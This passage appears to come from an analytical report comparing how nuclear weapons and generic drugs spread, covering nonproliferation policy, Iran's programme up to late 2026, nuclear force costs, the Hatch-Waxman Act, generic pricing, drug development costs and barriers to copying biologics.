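Kemp and Hymans can both be right, largely because they studied different countries. Kemp's sample includes Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Most countries with the technology stopped short of a bomb, apparently satisfied to have the option. Hymans studied only governments that had decided to build one. If the countries best able to make a bomb mostly stopped wanting one, those still trying would be slower and less competent than the early ones, even as the work became easier.

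Kemp also concedes much of Hymans's point. He says a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that weak institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He expects such weaknesses to limit only a small subset of future attempts, while Hymans expects them to limit most. But few governments try at all, so the two disagree less than it sounds.

How fast a competent government could now build a bomb is still disputed. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear programme whom Hymans quotes, say that any well-industrialised society could do it in under three years. Nobody has tested this, because none of the ten projects that began after 1970 was in a wealthy democracy. The long delays Hymans describes are therefore poor evidence of how long Japan or Germany would take. Kemp's history of centrifuges is better evidence, although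 centrifuges are only part of a weapons programme.

### What restricted supply and what reduced demand

Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by making them harder to build and by making leaders want them less. The NPT does both. It restricts supply mainly by forcing members that want a bomb to work in secret. Members may not run uninspected facilities, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the mere existence of one would probably indicate an illegal weapons programme, so these members cannot take the $200 million route. Secrecy accounts for part of the tenfold to fiftyfold increase in cost, but the estimate does not separate it from the effect of larger scale.

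Inspections were weak for most of this period. Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's huge secret project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Hymans argues that the treaty's inspections and export bans cannot explain the slowdown, because it was already under way in the 1970s and 1980s, when both were weak. This is a good argument against enforcement as the main cause of the delays, but a weaker one against the treaty as a whole, because the treaty may have worked by persuading capable countries not to start. In that case, the countries on Hymans's list would be the less capable ones.

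Export controls work almost entirely by restricting supply. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries began to coordinate their restrictions through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Libya evaded these controls in 1997, when it bought a complete set of equipment for an enrichment plant from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who also supplied a weapon design. Libya had still not produced a bomb when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it in its original packing crates.

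Controls probably did more harm to Iraq, whose programme came to depend on foreign suppliers that Hymans calls unreliable and exploitative. Controls can do little about a country that makes its own machines, so Kemp wants policy to concentrate on motives. The Office of Technology Assessment gave narrower advice. It recommended controlling the steps that a country finds hardest without outside help, and warned against expecting much from restricting things like supercomputers, which a first bomb does not require.

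Alliances reduce demand for nuclear weapons, because a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb and more to lose by building one. In the roundtable on Hymans's book, Michael Chase drew an awkward conclusion from its argument: the countries most likely to succeed quickly at building a bomb are well-run American allies such as South Korea and Japan, so reassuring them matters a great deal. South Korea started a weapons project in 1970 and dropped it about eight years later. The usual explanation is American pressure, which fits Kemp's view that most capable states value their economic and political ties more than a bomb.

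The effect of sanctions is harder to isolate. They can deprive a programme of money and imports, or persuade a government that it is not worth continuing. Libya is the obvious success, but it gave up its programme nine months after the invasion of Iraq, under long-standing American sanctions and after almost no progress in 33 years. Any of these might have been enough on its own. The threat of isolation also works best on countries with trade and allies to lose. Kemp lists North Korea, which had little trade and few allies, among the hard cases.

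Air strikes directly destroy a country's means of making nuclear weapons but may increase its desire for them. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a larger programme followed. Hymans argues that the reactor was not a real proliferation threat and that the attack provoked the secret weapons project by giving angry Iraqi scientists a reason to work for Saddam. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the project seems to have ended there. Two cases with different outcomes are too little evidence for a general rule.

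Seventeen projects are too few to separate the effects of half a dozen influences that often acted on the same country at once, and this problem affects every measure here.

### Iran up to late 2026

Hymans dates Iran's project to 1985. CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026) records that Ali Khamenei, Iran's long-time supreme leader, repeatedly denied that the country was building a bomb. In January 2013 Israeli intelligence estimated that Iran could not have one before 2015 or 2016. Iran had still not tested a weapon by November 2026, 41 years after Hymans's starting date.

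Hymans warned in a 2013 essay that bombing Iran could speed up its nuclear programme by rallying scientists who had been reluctant to build a bomb for the country's rulers. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran twice. A 12-day campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA that year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities again came under attack, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported.

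The strikes removed much of Iran's capacity, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about what remained. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025, and inspectors have never seen the Isfahan plant. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the first day of the 2025 campaign. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In August its director, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran still had "many capabilities" (Gardenswartz, *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains 'many capabilities'*, 2026).

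Diplomacy has not yet restored access. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026 that left the nuclear programme to later talks. Grossi said Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026) reported that by late October the IAEA had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in decades. In November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, ruled out sending any enriched material abroad, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026).

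At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim for the results of an attack, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

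It is therefore still unclear whether Hymans's prediction will hold. Iran has fewer plants, but it may also want a bomb more than it did. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad 2026), a study from the Berlin institute SWP, describes a move from "calculated latency" to "calculated ambiguity", or roughly from staying within reach of a bomb to keeping others guessing. Without inspections, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the strikes have stopped the programme or it is continuing in secret.

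### The price of staying at the leading edge

The leading nuclear powers have found no way to make their arsenals cheap. Every two years the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what American nuclear forces will cost over the next decade. The estimate was $348 billion for 2015–2024 and $400 billion for 2017–2026. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* put it at $756 billion, and the newest edition, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), raised it to $946 billion.

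Inflation accounts for some of this increase, because the figures are not adjusted for it. Each edition also drops two early years and adds two later, more expensive ones. Even for the eight years that the last two editions both cover, though, planned spending rose by $93 billion from one edition to the next. Nuclear forces received 3.9% of US defence funding in 2014 and 7.4% in 2025, and CBO expects their share to peak at 9.1% in 2031.

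The $946 billion includes $129 billion for the cost overruns that such programmes usually have. It leaves out the latest increase in the cost of Sentinel, a new land-based missile. That programme was 81% over budget, according to a Reuters report by Landay. The Defense Department accounts for 70% of the budgeted amount, which pays for submarines, missiles, bombers and warning systems. The other 30% is for the Energy Department, which looks after the warheads and the laboratories.

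ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025. The United States accounted for $69.2 billion of that, more than the other eight combined. Adjusted for inflation, the American figure was 1.5 to 2 times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, depending on the price index. China spent $13.5 billion, Britain $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion and France $7.7 billion.

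ICAN gives the increase over 2024 as both $16.8 billion and 19%, which do not quite agree. An increase of $16.8 billion implies a 2024 total of $102.0 billion and a rise of 16.5%. A 19% rise fits the $100.2 billion that ICAN originally published for 2024. The United States accounted for $12.4 billion of the increase.

The reliability of these totals depends on what governments disclose. The American figure is fairly reliable, and CBO's separate count for the 2025 fiscal year, $65.9 billion, is close to it. China publishes nothing usable, so ICAN assumes that 4% of its military spending goes on nuclear weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI warns that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

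North Korea spent the least, an estimated $656 million in 2025, and the United States spent about 105 times as much. The extra money buys more weapons, a better chance that they will survive an attack and more ways to deliver them. Much of its value depends on what rivals have, but a bomb's explosive power does not, so one like those of 1945 would destroy as much of a city today as it did then.

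## New drug costs and the law that created the modern generic industry, 1962–1984

A country that copied the bomb still had to build its own plants, even if it had the design. A company that copies a small-molecule drug, a compound simple enough for chemists to make by ordinary synthesis, is in nearly the opposite position. The material is usually cheap, and the expensive part is finding a compound that works and proving to a regulator that it is safe and effective.

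The company that first develops a drug, the originator, pays for the compounds that fail as well as the one that succeeds, while a copier needs only the successful one. Without patents, rivals could copy many new drugs too quickly for the originator to earn an adequate return, Cook argues in *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, a 1998 study for the Congressional Budget Office. Even with patents, only about three drugs in ten earned back the average cost of developing a drug.

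### Proving the same drug twice

Under a 1938 law, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. These required companies to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

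Proving that a drug works is slow because many patients get better anyway, so a company has to compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't take it. A 1983 study found that meeting all the requirements could take seven to ten years on average, as appeals judge Nichols noted in *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co* (1984).

The FDA then demanded much the same proof from companies that copied drugs, except for antibiotics and drugs from before 1962, where they only had to show that their version was equivalent to the original. For other drugs, they had to more or less repeat the originator's tests, because the unpublished results were trade secrets. The FDA sometimes accepted published studies instead, but it estimated that the published evidence was inadequate for 85% of post-1962 drugs.

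The repeated trials taught doctors little and exposed more people to experiments. President Carter's health secretary, Joseph Califano, had given the risk to these people as one reason to change the rules, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984).

Repeating the trials was also a poor investment. The first company to copy a drug got no patent in return, and once the FDA had approved its version, later companies could more easily rely on published evidence and enter the market more cheaply. Cook identified just 15 cases before 1984 in which a generic company had won approval for a post-1962 drug by repeating the trials. In the 11 cases with a known patent expiry date, the copy arrived an average of 3.1 years after expiry. In 1983, only 35% of the top-selling post-1962 drugs with expired patents, excluding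 antibiotics, had a generic version.

Originators complained too, because the 1962 rules had shortened the time they could sell a drug under patent. A patent lasted 17 years from the day it was granted, and that term kept running while the company tested the drug and the FDA reviewed it. Drugs approved between 1978 and 1982 had just over nine years of patent left on average. However, the same rules often gave the originator a further monopoly after the patent expired.

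### Roche v. Bolar

Roche's patent on flurazepam, the active ingredient in its sleeping pill Dalmane, ran until 17 January 1984. Bolar, a generic manufacturer, knew that approval for a copy could take more than two years, so in early 1983 it decided to start seeking approval before the patent expired. It obtained five kilograms of flurazepam from a foreign manufacturer to make capsules for the tests the FDA required. Roche sued in July. Bolar did not plan to sell its copy until the patent expired, so the dispute was over whether testing alone was infringement.

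A federal trial court in New York sided with Bolar in October 1983, treating the tests as a minor experiment. The appeals court reversed the decision on 23 April 1984. Nichols, who wrote the opinion, accepted that patent law allowed experiments for amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry". But he found that Bolar was experimenting for business and that, although it used little of the drug, the money at stake was substantial.

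By then the patent had expired, so Roche asked for an order to destroy Bolar's test data. The appeals court left the remedy to the trial court but hinted that it disliked destroying research that might benefit people's health.

The ruling meant that other generic companies could not begin the required tests in the United States until a patent had expired, which would give originators an estimated two years or more of extra monopoly. Nichols left the question of whether this was good policy to Congress, which was already considering one bill to speed up generic drugs and another to lengthen drug patents.

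### The bargain in Congress

Neither side had passed its own bill. The Senate had unanimously passed a proposal for longer patents, but a similar bill narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in September 1982. Henry Waxman, a congressman who opposed longer patents, then introduced a generic drug bill of only a page and a half. He negotiated with the trade associations of the originators and the generic companies, and expanded the bill into a package that both could support. Senator Orrin Hatch presented it as a compromise between two parts of an industry that had often blocked each other's proposals, according to the Congressional Record (1984). President Reagan signed it on 24 September 1984, five months after the Bolar ruling.

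The U.S. *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984*, better known as the Hatch-Waxman Act, gave generic companies a cheap route to approval, the right to test their copies before the patent expired and a reward for challenging weak patents. It gave originators longer patents, separate periods of protection from copies and an automatic delay in a challenger's approval when they sued.

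Some of the bill's terms moved in the originators' favour before it became law. The version that a committee of the House of Representatives (1984) reported in June had an 18-month delay for lawsuits and four years of protection for unpatentable drugs. The final Act increased these to 30 months and five years. The Congressional Record shows that the House voted down an amendment to keep the delay at 18 months.

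Some originators still opposed the bill, arguing that it would hamper research and unconstitutionally take property from patent owners. Congressman Carlos Moorhead proposed allowing generic tests only in the last year of an extended patent. The House Judiciary Committee calculated that, under his amendment, tests involving a patent granted in 1985 and extended by five years could not start until 2006. It rejected the amendment because the tests would do little harm to the originator, which would still have the market to itself until the patent expired.

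### How a copy wins approval

A generic company files an *abbreviated application*, which must show that its drug has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route into the body as the original, and essentially the same label. The company must also show that it can manufacture the drug properly. The FDA may not demand anything beyond what the Act lists, so it cannot bring back the duplicate trials.

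The main scientific requirement is *bioequivalence*. Two versions of a drug are bioequivalent if, at the same dose and under similar conditions, there is no significant difference in how fast or how completely the body absorbs the active ingredient. Researchers typically test this by giving both versions to volunteers and measuring drug levels in their blood over several hours. If the same molecule reaches the blood in the same amount and at the same rate, it should have the same effects, so the results of the original trials apply to the copy too.

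The generic company does not need to see those trials because its application relies on FDA's earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective (FDA, *Small Business Assistance*, 2016).

The *research safe harbour* reversed the Bolar ruling. It lets a company make, use or sell a patented drug while the patent is in force, solely for purposes reasonably related to preparing information for drug regulators. The company can therefore have its approval ready on the day the patent expires.

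### What the originator receives

*Patent-term restoration* gives back some of the time that a drug spends in testing and review. Only time after the patent office grants the patent counts. If T is the years of human testing in that period, R the years of FDA review and L the years of patent left at approval, the extension is the smallest of three numbers:

T/2 + R, 5, and 14 − L

A drug with 14 years of patent life left gets no extension. The originator can extend only one patent per drug, and it loses credit for any time it did not pursue approval diligently.

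*Data exclusivity* protects a drug even without a patent. Nobody may file an abbreviated application to copy a drug with a new active ingredient until five years after the FDA approves it, or four years if the copier challenges a patent. If a new version of an existing drug needed new clinical trials for approval, the FDA cannot let copies of that version onto the market for three years, but it can still approve copies of the old one.

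### Challenging a patent

The originator must tell the FDA which patents cover its drug, and the agency publishes them in a list called the Orange Book. For each patent, the copier must declare one of four things: that the originator has not filed the patent information, that the patent has expired, that the copier will wait for it to expire, or that the patent is invalid or the copy will not infringe it. A copier that makes the last declaration starts a *patent challenge* and must send the patent owner its detailed reasons.

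If the owner sues within 45 days, the copy's approval cannot take effect for 30 months, a delay called the *30-month stay*, unless the copier wins in court sooner. If nobody sues, approval can take effect as soon as the FDA is satisfied. The Act treats the application as an infringement, which lets a court settle the dispute before the copier has sold any of the drug. The owner can collect damages only if the copier has made or sold the drug commercially.

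An originator can list a weak patent fairly easily, because the FDA does not check whether the patents it publishes cover the drug. Copiers can challenge such patents in court, but a copier that wins may open the market to its rivals too. The Act therefore gives the first challenger a *180-day reward*, during which the FDA cannot let later challengers onto the market. The 180 days originally started when the first challenger began selling or when a court ruled against the patent, whichever came first.

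If neither happened, the 180-day exclusivity period never began and later challengers could not enter the market. A later FDA study found that some companies settled their lawsuits by agreeing to delay the first generic, which "parked" the exclusivity and blocked other copies. Congress substantially amended the provision in 2003, according to Korn, Lietzan and Scott's *A New History and Discussion of 180-Day Exclusivity*.

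A first challenger can now forfeit the reward, for instance by failing to get tentative FDA approval within 30 months. In August 2026, a federal appeals court tightened the test for excusing this failure in its *Norwich v. Kennedy* ruling (FDA Law Blog, *A Costly 180*). Lawyers expect more forfeitures as a result (Robertson, 2026).

### One drug from patent to copy

Suppose a company applies for a patent on a new drug on 1 January 1985 and begins testing it on people a year later. The patent office grants the patent on 1 January 1988, so it will expire on 1 January 2005. The company applies to the FDA at the start of 1993, after seven years of testing, and wins approval at the start of 1995, when the patent has ten years left. These testing and review times are typical of those Cook reports.

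Five years of testing and two of review came after the patent was granted, so the formula gives an extension of 4.5 years. The 14-year limit cuts this to four years, and the patent expires on 1 January 2009. In 1994 Congress changed the standard patent term to 20 years from filing, but without the extension this drug's patent would have expired in January 2005 under either rule.

| Rules that apply | Earliest likely generic sale |
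|---|---|
| Before the Act, with testing only after patent expiry | Late 2008, if anyone paid for the trials |
| Abbreviated application, but no safe harbour | About January 2007 |
| Abbreviated application and safe harbour | January 2005 |
| The same, plus patent-term restoration | January 2009 |
| The full Act, with a patent challenge and a lawsuit | July 2002, or sooner if the copier wins |
| The full Act, if the drug had no patent | About January 2001 |

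The late 2008 date comes from five of Cook's pre-1984 cases, in which the copier applied after the patent had expired and entered the market an average of 3.9 years after expiry. The second row adds the about two years that Congress expected bioequivalence testing and approval to take if they could not start until the patent expired. In the last row, five years of data exclusivity run until January 2000, and Cook allows at least another year for approval.

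A company challenging the patent can apply in January 1999, four years after the original drug's approval. If the originator sues that year, the Act extends the stay until July 2002, seven and a half years after that approval. The stay would end on the same date for a company that applied in January 2000 and was sued immediately. Applying early doesn't end the stay sooner, but it gives the court and the FDA more time. The FDA needed that time because its decisions took 33 to 34 months on average in the mid-1990s, although the Act required it to decide within 180 days.

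If the case is undecided in July 2002, the first challenger can start selling but risks heavy damages if it later loses. Other challengers must wait until late December. If the originator wins, copies normally can't be sold until 2009.

The originator can also protect some of its sales by introducing a new version of the drug. If it wins approval in January 2008 for a once-a-day version that required new clinical trials, generic makers must wait until January 2011 to sell copies of that version. Copies of the original can still go on sale in 2009, but by then the company may have persuaded many patients to switch.

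### Engineered diffusion

Without a patent challenge, the full Act moves this drug's generic date only from late 2008 to January 2009. Cook found a similarly small net change on average, because patent extensions and data exclusivity delayed copies by 2.8 years, while easier approval cut the wait after patent expiry from more than three years to less than three months. The chance of a drug being copied at all changed far more. By the mid-1990s, nearly all top-selling drugs had a generic version once their protection ended.

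The Hatch-Waxman Act is an example of *engineered diffusion*, in which the law sets both how long the first maker can sell without competition from copies and how cheaply others can follow. The waiting-time formula fits this case poorly because it assumes that costs fall gradually. Congress removed a copier's largest cost, repeating the trials, by changing the rules, and the remaining wait depends mostly on legal dates. Nuclear treaties and export controls also used law to affect the spread of a technology, but they were meant to prevent copying, whereas the Act delays copying and then makes it easy.

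State laws and insurers also increased generic competition. By 1980 most states let pharmacists substitute a generic for the brand a doctor had prescribed, and insurers later encouraged substitution. Cook estimates that greater generic competition from all these causes, including the Act, reduced the average return from marketing a new drug by about 12%, even after counting the longer patents. That probably made a few marginal drugs unprofitable. But originators' research spending rose from 14.7% of sales in 1983 to 19.4% in 1995, so there is no obvious sign that the Act discouraged research overall.

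Longer patents were also a fairly inefficient way to pay originators. Cook calculates that an extra year of patent protection would raise a new drug's expected profits by about $12 million, in 1990 dollars, while finishing the FDA's review a year sooner would raise them by about $22 million. The extra patent year adds profits only at the end of the drug's protected life, whereas a faster review brings all its sales forward and gets the drug to patients earlier.

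## Generic prices, new drug costs and medicines that stay hard to copy, 1984–2026

In 1984, when the Hatch-Waxman Act freed generic drug makers from repeating the original manufacturer's clinical trials, generics made up 18.6% of American retail prescriptions. The share reached 36.0% in 1994 and 74.5% in 2009, according to Berndt and Aitken's *Brand Loyalty, Generic Entry and Price Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (2010). By 2025 it was 89%, according to the *2026 Savings Report* (2026) from the Association for Accessible Medicines, the generic makers' trade body.

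Some of this growth came from pharmacists choosing generics more often. When a generic was available, they dispensed it 84% of the time in 2003 and 92% in 2009. The rest came from more drugs losing protection. Drugs with a generic version made up 64% of prescriptions in 2003 and 81% in 2009. Berndt and Aitken attribute this increase partly to a shortage of successful new drugs, so the trailing edge gained market share partly because the leading edge was advancing slowly.

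Generics account for a much smaller share of spending than of prescriptions. In 2025, by the trade association's figures, 4 billion generic prescriptions cost $106 billion and 485 million brand prescriptions cost $804 billion, or about $27 and $1,660 each. That gives generics 11.6% of spending, which is probably too low. The association's total of $910 billion presumably includes money that brand companies later return as rebates. IQVIA's *US medicine use climbs amid continued affordability and access challenges* (2026) counts what manufacturers keep and puts total spending at $606 billion. If all the rebates were subtracted from brand spending, the generic share would be roughly 17%.

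Brand-name and generic drug prices have moved in opposite directions. BenefitsPRO (2022) reported on a Congressional Budget Office analysis of Medicare's drug benefit for older Americans between 2009 and 2018. The average price of a brand-name prescription rose from $149 to $353 after rebates, but the average for all prescriptions fell from $57 to $50 because patients switched to generics. Brand-name prices rose because companies launched new drugs at higher prices and raised the prices of existing ones, according to Axios' *The drugs pushing prescription prices down for Medicare patients* (2022). The analysis left out drugs given in hospitals and doctors' offices, which tend to cost more.

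### How competition lowers the price of a copy

*Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, an FDA analysis by Conrad and Lutter (2019), is the usual source for how far generic prices fall. They studied 181 products sold in retail pharmacies whose first generic arrived between 2015 and 2017. For each month, they divided the average generic price by the brand's price in the three months before the generic arrived. They calculated this ratio using the price the manufacturer receives and again using the price on the pharmacy's invoice, which includes the wholesaler's markup.

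| Generic producers | Median fall, manufacturer's price | Median fall, pharmacy's invoice price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% |
| 6 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 or more | 99% | 98% |

The bottom row suggests that making the pills accounts for a tiny part of the price of a brand-name drug. But few of the drugs reached that row during the study. Products had only one or two generic producers in 61% of the monthly observations, and six or more in just 14%. The median fall in the manufacturer's price across the whole sample was 60%.

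The table also doesn't show what would happen if one more company started making a given drug, because large markets attract more producers and may differ from small markets in other ways. ASPE's *Effect of Market Entry on Generic Drug Prices* (2025), a study by the US health department, used Medicare data for 2007–2022 and found much smaller falls. Prices dropped by 20% with about three competitors, and by 70–80% with ten or more after three years. Both studies found lower prices where there were more competitors, but they differ on how many competitors accompany a given price drop.

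Prices also fall faster after generic entry than they used to. Berndt and Aitken found that two years after entry, the price had fallen to 65% of its level at entry in their 1994 figures, but to 27% in those for 2009.

### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from under $1 billion to almost $3 billion. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the highest well-known estimate, based on a confidential survey of ten drug companies. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) uses public company accounts instead. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, divides the total research spending of 268 companies among drugs according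 to how many patients were in their trials and for how long.

| | DiMasi and colleagues | Wouters and colleagues | Mulcahy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs studied | 106, first tested in people 1995–2007 | 63 of the 355 approved 2009–2018 | 38 approved in 2019 |
| Mean spending on the drug itself | – | $374 million | $369 million |
| Mean with failures | $1,395 million | $1,032 million | – |
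| Mean with failures and cost of capital | $2,558 million | $1,559 million | $1,310 million |
| Median with failures and cost of capital | – | $1,142 million | $708 million |
| Yearly cost of capital | 10.5% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Year of dollars | 2013 | 2018 | 2019 |

Wouters and the RAND team give nearly the same estimate of what companies spend directly on a successful drug. Most of the final figure comes from two adjustments.

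One is for failures, since only 13.8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, by the estimate Wouters and his co-authors used. They divided spending in the first phase of trials by 0.138, so every $10 million that a successful drug cost at this stage counts as $72 million. The result is very sensitive to such rates. The original 2020 paper used too high a success rate for drugs entering the second phase and gave a median of $985 million, which people still quote. A correction in 2022 raised the median to $1,142 million.

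The other adjustment is for the *cost of capital*, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug. At 10.5% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million, and at the RAND team's 8.1% it counts as $218 million. The cost of capital is a real cost to investors, although no one pays it in cash. It makes up 45% of the total that DiMasi and his co-authors reported.

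Their total, $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars, is still much higher than Wouters's, even though both used the same cost of capital. Much of the gap seems to come from spending on laboratory and animal research before human trials. DiMasi and his co-authors put this at 42.9% of the total. When Wouters and colleagues assumed the same share for every drug in their sample, their mean rose to $2.6 billion. For the 19 drugs where they could see this spending, however, the median share was only 9.6%, which is probably too low because companies often don't assign early research to a particular drug.

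The samples differ too. The DiMasi survey covered drugs that companies, many of them large, had developed themselves. Outsiders can't check the companies' answers, and the centre that ran the survey gets some of its money from the industry. The Wouters study could include only companies that published their spending on individual drugs. These companies tended to be smaller and may have operated more cheaply. The RAND sample left out privately held companies.

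A few drugs that were very expensive to develop also pull the mean well above the median. Excluding two of the RAND team's 38 drugs lowers the mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million. The median better reflects the cost of a typical drug, but the industry must also recover the cost of the expensive ones, so the mean is a better guide to what it has to earn.

Estimates from other studies mostly fall within the same range. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) found a mean cost of $173 million for the drug itself, $516 million including failures, and $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), a review, found estimates from $944 million to $2,826 million in 2019 prices.

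Copying a drug costs far less than even the lowest of these totals. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that developing an ordinary generic cost $1–5 million. The imitators in Mansfield's study paid 65% of the innovator's cost on average, whereas a generic company pays well under 1%.

### Eroom's law

New drugs have become more expensive to develop. The analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this *Eroom's law*, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law. Scannell later put the decline by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold, even though research tools such as DNA sequencing had become far cheaper.

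Similarly, costs rose 8.5% a year after inflation between the last two DiMasi surveys, doubling about every eight and a half years. Spending on clinical trials per approved drug grew 2.6-fold. Much of this increase came from failures, because the share of drugs entering trials that won approval fell from 21.5% to 11.8%. That alone would have raised trial spending per approved drug 1.8-fold.

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* also discusses. They called one the "better than the Beatles" problem. New pop songs would struggle to sell if everybody could have the Beatles' records for almost nothing and never tired of them, and new drugs face much the same competition from old ones. A new treatment for high blood pressure must improve on several good generics that cost pennies a day, and proving a small improvement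 takes a large trial.

The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators tighten their rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them. The "throw money at it" tendency is to add staff and projects in the hope of beating rivals to a discovery. The "basic research–brute force" bias is too much faith in molecular biology and in testing huge numbers of compounds against a single biological target. These methods made early research far more productive, but drugs that looked good in the laboratory kept failing in patients.

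The Beatles problem matters most here because it means a cheap trailing edge can make the leading edge more expensive. It is hard to say how much of the decline this problem explains. It should be worst for diseases with effective older drugs and mild for those with none, which may be one reason companies have moved towards cancer and rare diseases.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell describes a modest improvement since then, but with fewer patients eligible for each new drug. Counting approvals gives a drug for a few hundred people the same weight as one for millions, which overstates the recovery. The number of approvals also varies from year to year. The FDA's main drug centre approved only 37 new drugs in 2022, the fewest since 2016. The RAND team found that research spending per patient-month of trials, adjusted for inflation, barely changed between 2014 and 2019.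 Costs may therefore be rising more slowly, but nothing suggests that companies have regained much of the hundredfold loss.

### Medicines that stay hard to copy

The cheap copies so far have been of small molecules. *Biologics*, such as antibodies, are harder to copy because living cells make them, and small changes in the process can alter the product. A company copying one has to develop its own cell line and show that its version, called a *biosimilar*, has no clinically meaningful differences from the original. The FTC estimated in 2009 that this would cost $100–200 million and take eight to ten years.

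Congress created the first short route to US approval for most copies of biologic medicines in 2010. It also gave makers of the original biologics 12 years of exclusivity, compared with five for small molecules. The FDA approved the first biosimilar under the new law in March 2015, according to Long's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee. The Association for Accessible Medicines (2025) estimates that biosimilars saved $20.2 billion in 2024, about 4% of the $467 billion saved by all generics and biosimilars. These figures depend on guesses about what people would have paid otherwise, but the gap between biosimilar savings and the total is large.

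Regulators can lower this barrier. The FDA had generally expected biosimilar makers to run a trial comparing how well their version and the original work in patients. In October 2025 it proposed to drop that trial. The agency said that these trials cost $24 million on average and take one to three years, and that laboratory tests are usually better at detecting differences between the two drugs.

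Even a copier with an approved product may face a *patent thicket*, a large number of overlapping patents on one drug. AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira, a biologic, went on sale in the United States in 2003, and its main patent expired in 2016. By then AbbVie had many other patents on how to make and use the drug, and it eventually held more than 130. The FDA approved a biosimilar in September 2016, but none went on sale in the United States until January 2023, though biosimilars had been available in Europe since October 2018. AbbVie took in more than $18 billion from Humira in the United States in 2022.

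A patent thicket can keep a copier out even if most of its patents are weak. Suppose a copier faces 30 patents and has a 90% chance of defeating each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4%. In practice, challenges often succeed or fail together, which improves the copier's odds, but fighting 30 patents still takes a lot of time and money.

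An originator can also pay a challenger to delay its generic, an arrangement called a *pay-for-delay* settlement. Suppose the originator earns $1 billion a year from a drug without competition. After a generic arrives, it would earn $400 million and the generic company $100 million, so competition would reduce their combined earnings by $500 million a year. If the originator instead pays the generic company $200 million a year to wait, both companies earn more than they would by competing, and buyers keep paying the high price.

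In 2010 the FTC found that settlements with such payments kept generics off the market an average of 17 months longer than settlements without them, and estimated that these deals cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the deals can break competition law, but that courts must judge each one individually.

### When a copy becomes too cheap

The price of an old drug can also fall so far that companies stop making it. Conrad and Lutter note that very low generic prices may sometimes be related to shortages. In its *2025 Savings Report* (2025), the Association for Accessible Medicines blames three decades of falling prices for a growing risk that drugs will run short or disappear. The association represents companies that would like higher prices, but the independent economists Ernst Berndt, Rena Conti and Stephen Murphy have similar worries. They found that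 competition among generic makers weakens over time, which may lead to higher prices for older treatments and to shortages (Mezher, *Report Highlights Cracks in the Market for Generic Competition*, 2017).

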